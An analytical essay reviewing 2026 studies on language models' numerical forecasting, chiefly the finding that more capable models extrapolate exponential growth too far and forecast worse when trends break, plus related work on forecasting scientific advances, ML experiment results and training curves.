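A negative correlation between a model's capability and its forecasting accuracy was first found in a strategy game, described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026). Computer-controlled civilizations compete, and a model reads a report on the state of the game at turn 60, then forecasts quantities such as the number of cities or the size of a treasury 30 to 210 turns later. More capable models did better at 30 turns and worse at 210. At the longest horizon, the correlation was negative for the four quantities that often decline and positive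 for the other two, one of which, the number of known technologies, can never fall. Only the result for treasuries was statistically significant on its own.

A game has too many moving parts to show what causes this, so Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model that divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. Each day,

new infections = β × S × I/N

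and a fixed share of the infected recover. While almost everyone is susceptible, infections grow exponentially. At a randomly chosen date, a public-health intervention reduces the transmission rate β by 30 to 70 percent. The models saw the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

More capable models forecast these epidemics worse, with a correlation of −0.62. In a control experiment, the series grew linearly, dropped suddenly and then resumed their growth. Here the more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.61. They also did better when the drop was permanent (+0.70), so a sudden fall is not enough to produce the effect. (The paper's appendices describe the first control differently, once as showing no correlation and once as +0.52, but never as negative.)

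Merrill and colleagues attribute the turn in these epidemics to the intervention, but their settings suggest that many would have turned without it. With mid-range values, infections grow by about 26 percent a day and peak about 47 days after the first cases, because the virus runs out of people to infect. The first cases appear between days 10 and 29, so a typical epidemic peaks around day 67, before the intervention, which comes between days 70 and 149. Some series may already have been slowing within the 60 days shown. Extending the same growth for 210 days would mean 70 doublings, a factor of about 10^21, in a population of at most one million.

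### Checks on real data

The pattern also appeared in several real series, which the models again saw as numbers without labels:

| Series | Forecast horizon | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | 30 turns | +0.67 |
| Strategy game | 210 turns | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | up to 210 days | −0.62 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
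| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and inflation series because their trends later broke, so these series can't show how often such failures would occur in practice. The measles data are a better test because they cover all 1,339 usable seasons, mild or severe, but every season starts at a summer low and ends after the epidemic has peaked, so the trend always turns. Influenza, which rises less steeply, showed no reliable correlation.

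They also did not test exponential growth that continues. More capable models did better on the game and on measles at short range, before most of the turning points, and they might well do better on a trend that lasts.

The negative correlations are also imprecise, because they are based on fewer than 30 models, many closely related. The 95 percent interval for the game at 210 turns runs from −0.72 to −0.02. Keeping only the most capable model from each release family strengthens that correlation to −0.68, but leaving out three Mistral models weakens the correlation for measles at 16 weeks from −0.40 to −0.20.

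### What happens to the upper tail

Merrill and colleagues propose that more capable models pick up the growth more precisely and extend it further, which raises the upper end of their forecasts but not the lower end. When the curve turns, the p90 is then far above the outcome. Scoring each percentile separately supports this. For the four game quantities that often decline, the correlation for p90 fell from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210, while the correlation for p10 changed little.

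More capable models gave wider ranges, but the lower end stayed in place, and at the longest horizons it was too high. Lee and colleagues report that about half of the treasuries at those horizons ended below the stated 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have.

The upper end of the forecasts is harder to interpret. About 90 percent of outcomes should fall below a model's p90, but only 61 percent did in the game at 210 turns, and only 21 percent did for measles at 16 weeks. The models had therefore usually set their p90 too low, though the more capable ones came closer to 90 percent. The more capable models still had worse average errors because, when they guessed too high, they missed by very large amounts. On measles, OpenAI's o4-mini and at least two other models had average errors above 100,000 cases, while the Mistral models' averages were around 400.

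The ranking thus depends on how the forecasts are scored. When Merrill and colleagues converted the same game forecasts into probabilities of passing a threshold, the correlation changed from −0.51 to +0.50. A hospital that needs to know only whether cases will exceed its beds might be better off with the more capable model, but a hospital that plans its purchases around the p90 might not.

A comparison within one model family helps separate the possible causes. Merrill and colleagues took Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, before and after post-training. Each version continued 100 simulated epidemics and 100 linear series ten times, and the spread of the continuations served as its forecast. The median errors (CRPS) at 210 days were:

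| Version | Epidemics | Linear series |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, before post-training | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, after post-training | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, before post-training | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, after post-training | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Larger model size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they increased the error far more than either did alone. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold in 41 percent of epidemics for the smaller model and 63 percent for the larger. Because the linear series in this experiment did not crash, the results don't show whether the epidemics' growth or the crash that followed was responsible. Post-training also combines several steps, and the results don't show which of them made the forecasts worse.

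### Warnings and labels as remedies

The simplest remedy was a sentence warning that "the current trend may or may not continue." It did not help on COVID-19 or hyperinflation, where the correlations remained at −0.60 and −0.50. On house prices, it weakened the correlation to −0.26, too small to distinguish from zero.

Telling the models what the numbers represented worked better in some cases. Naming the country and start date changed the correlation for COVID-19 from −0.49 to +0.39. Memory may partly explain this change, because newer models' training texts describe how the pandemic went. Naming the subject also weakened the effect for house prices, measles and the simulated epidemics. It changed nothing for hyperinflation, even though models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly.

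A language model can mention that a trend might break without accounting for this in its forecast. When Claude Opus 4.6 extrapolated Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation. It still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

In the experiments on numerical series, Merrill and colleagues set most models to reason as little as possible. But letting three of the most capable models reason longer about some of the measles series changed the long-range correlations by less than 0.03. None of the models was newer than Opus 4.6, so it is unknown whether systems such as GPT-6 Astra make the same errors.

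### Compared with people

People usually underestimate exponential growth, whereas the capable models' worst errors came from extending growth too far. But growth continued in the human experiments, while the trend broke in these series, so a person who underestimated growth might have scored well here. Models can also forecast too low, as they did for measles at 16 weeks, where about 90 percent of outcomes were above their median forecast. No one has given people and models the same accelerating series in large enough numbers to compare them. Lee and colleagues had ten people answer 24 questions about the game, but their combined forecasts were no better than spreading the probability evenly over all the answers.

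### Forecasting discoveries and experiments

Language models tend to predict that advances will come later than they do. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models when particular scientific advances would become public. For advances after each model's training data ended, every model's median answer was too late, by between 4 months (Llama 3.3) and 26 months (GPT-4o).

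The design of the test exaggerates this delay. It includes only advances published by March 2026, and GPT-5.4's training data run to August 2025. If GPT-5.4 forecast a date after that, the forecast could be at most about seven months too early, but it could be years too late. The test also leaves out advances that the models expected in 2026 but that have not happened yet. The same narrow window explains why always guessing the average date scored 0.857 out of 1, compared with GPT-5.4's 0.270.

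People did somewhat better than GPT-4o at estimating when 100 advances in AI occurred, given the same background information. The score for each estimate was e^(−0.1 × months of error), and people averaged 0.65 against the model's 0.54. If errors were all the same size within each group, these averages would correspond to errors of about four months for people and six for the model. However, the people answered after the advances had happened and had to skip any they recognized.

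Models are also less cautious about the results of machine-learning experiments than they seem. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had five models predict how 269 changes to a program would affect its score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49 percent of the variation. When the score actually changed by 1 unit, Opus 5.5 had predicted a change of about 0.61 on average, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. But any forecaster who is unsure should predict changes smaller than the most extreme ones that occur. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 unit, the actual change averaged about 0.8 (0.49/0.61), so by that measure its predictions were slightly too large.

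*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested extrapolation more directly by giving 11 models the first fifth of a real training run, together with its settings and code, and asking for the rest of the curve. On smooth loss curves, which level off, GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error was about a third of the error from repeating the last value, and slightly lower than that of the best curve-fitting program. On noisy reward curves from reinforcement learning, the best model's error was 43 percent lower than the error from repeating the last value, compared with 13 percent lower for the best program in the main comparison. Neither the models nor the programs could reliably predict which runs would fail.

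Describing a coming change did help the models' forecasts. In one test, Zhao and colleagues altered the training code so that the change took effect only after the part of the curve shown to the models. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would do better in all 36 pairs of runs. Picking the run that was ahead at the end of the visible curve was right in only 46 percent of pairs.

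No one seems to have given language models a series of AI capability measurements, such as METR's time horizons, and scored a large set of their forecasts. The closest attempt is a set of open questions that Wu and colleagues put to their six models. The models had to predict when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, would rise from 79.6 percent in April 2026 to 83 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4 percent in May, earlier than any of the six had predicted. They also forecast the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, which was then 56.8 percent without tools. Their forecasts for October 2027 ranged from 62 to 74 percent. DeepSeek R1 predicted 64 percent for April 2027 and 62 percent six months later, although the best score to date cannot fall.
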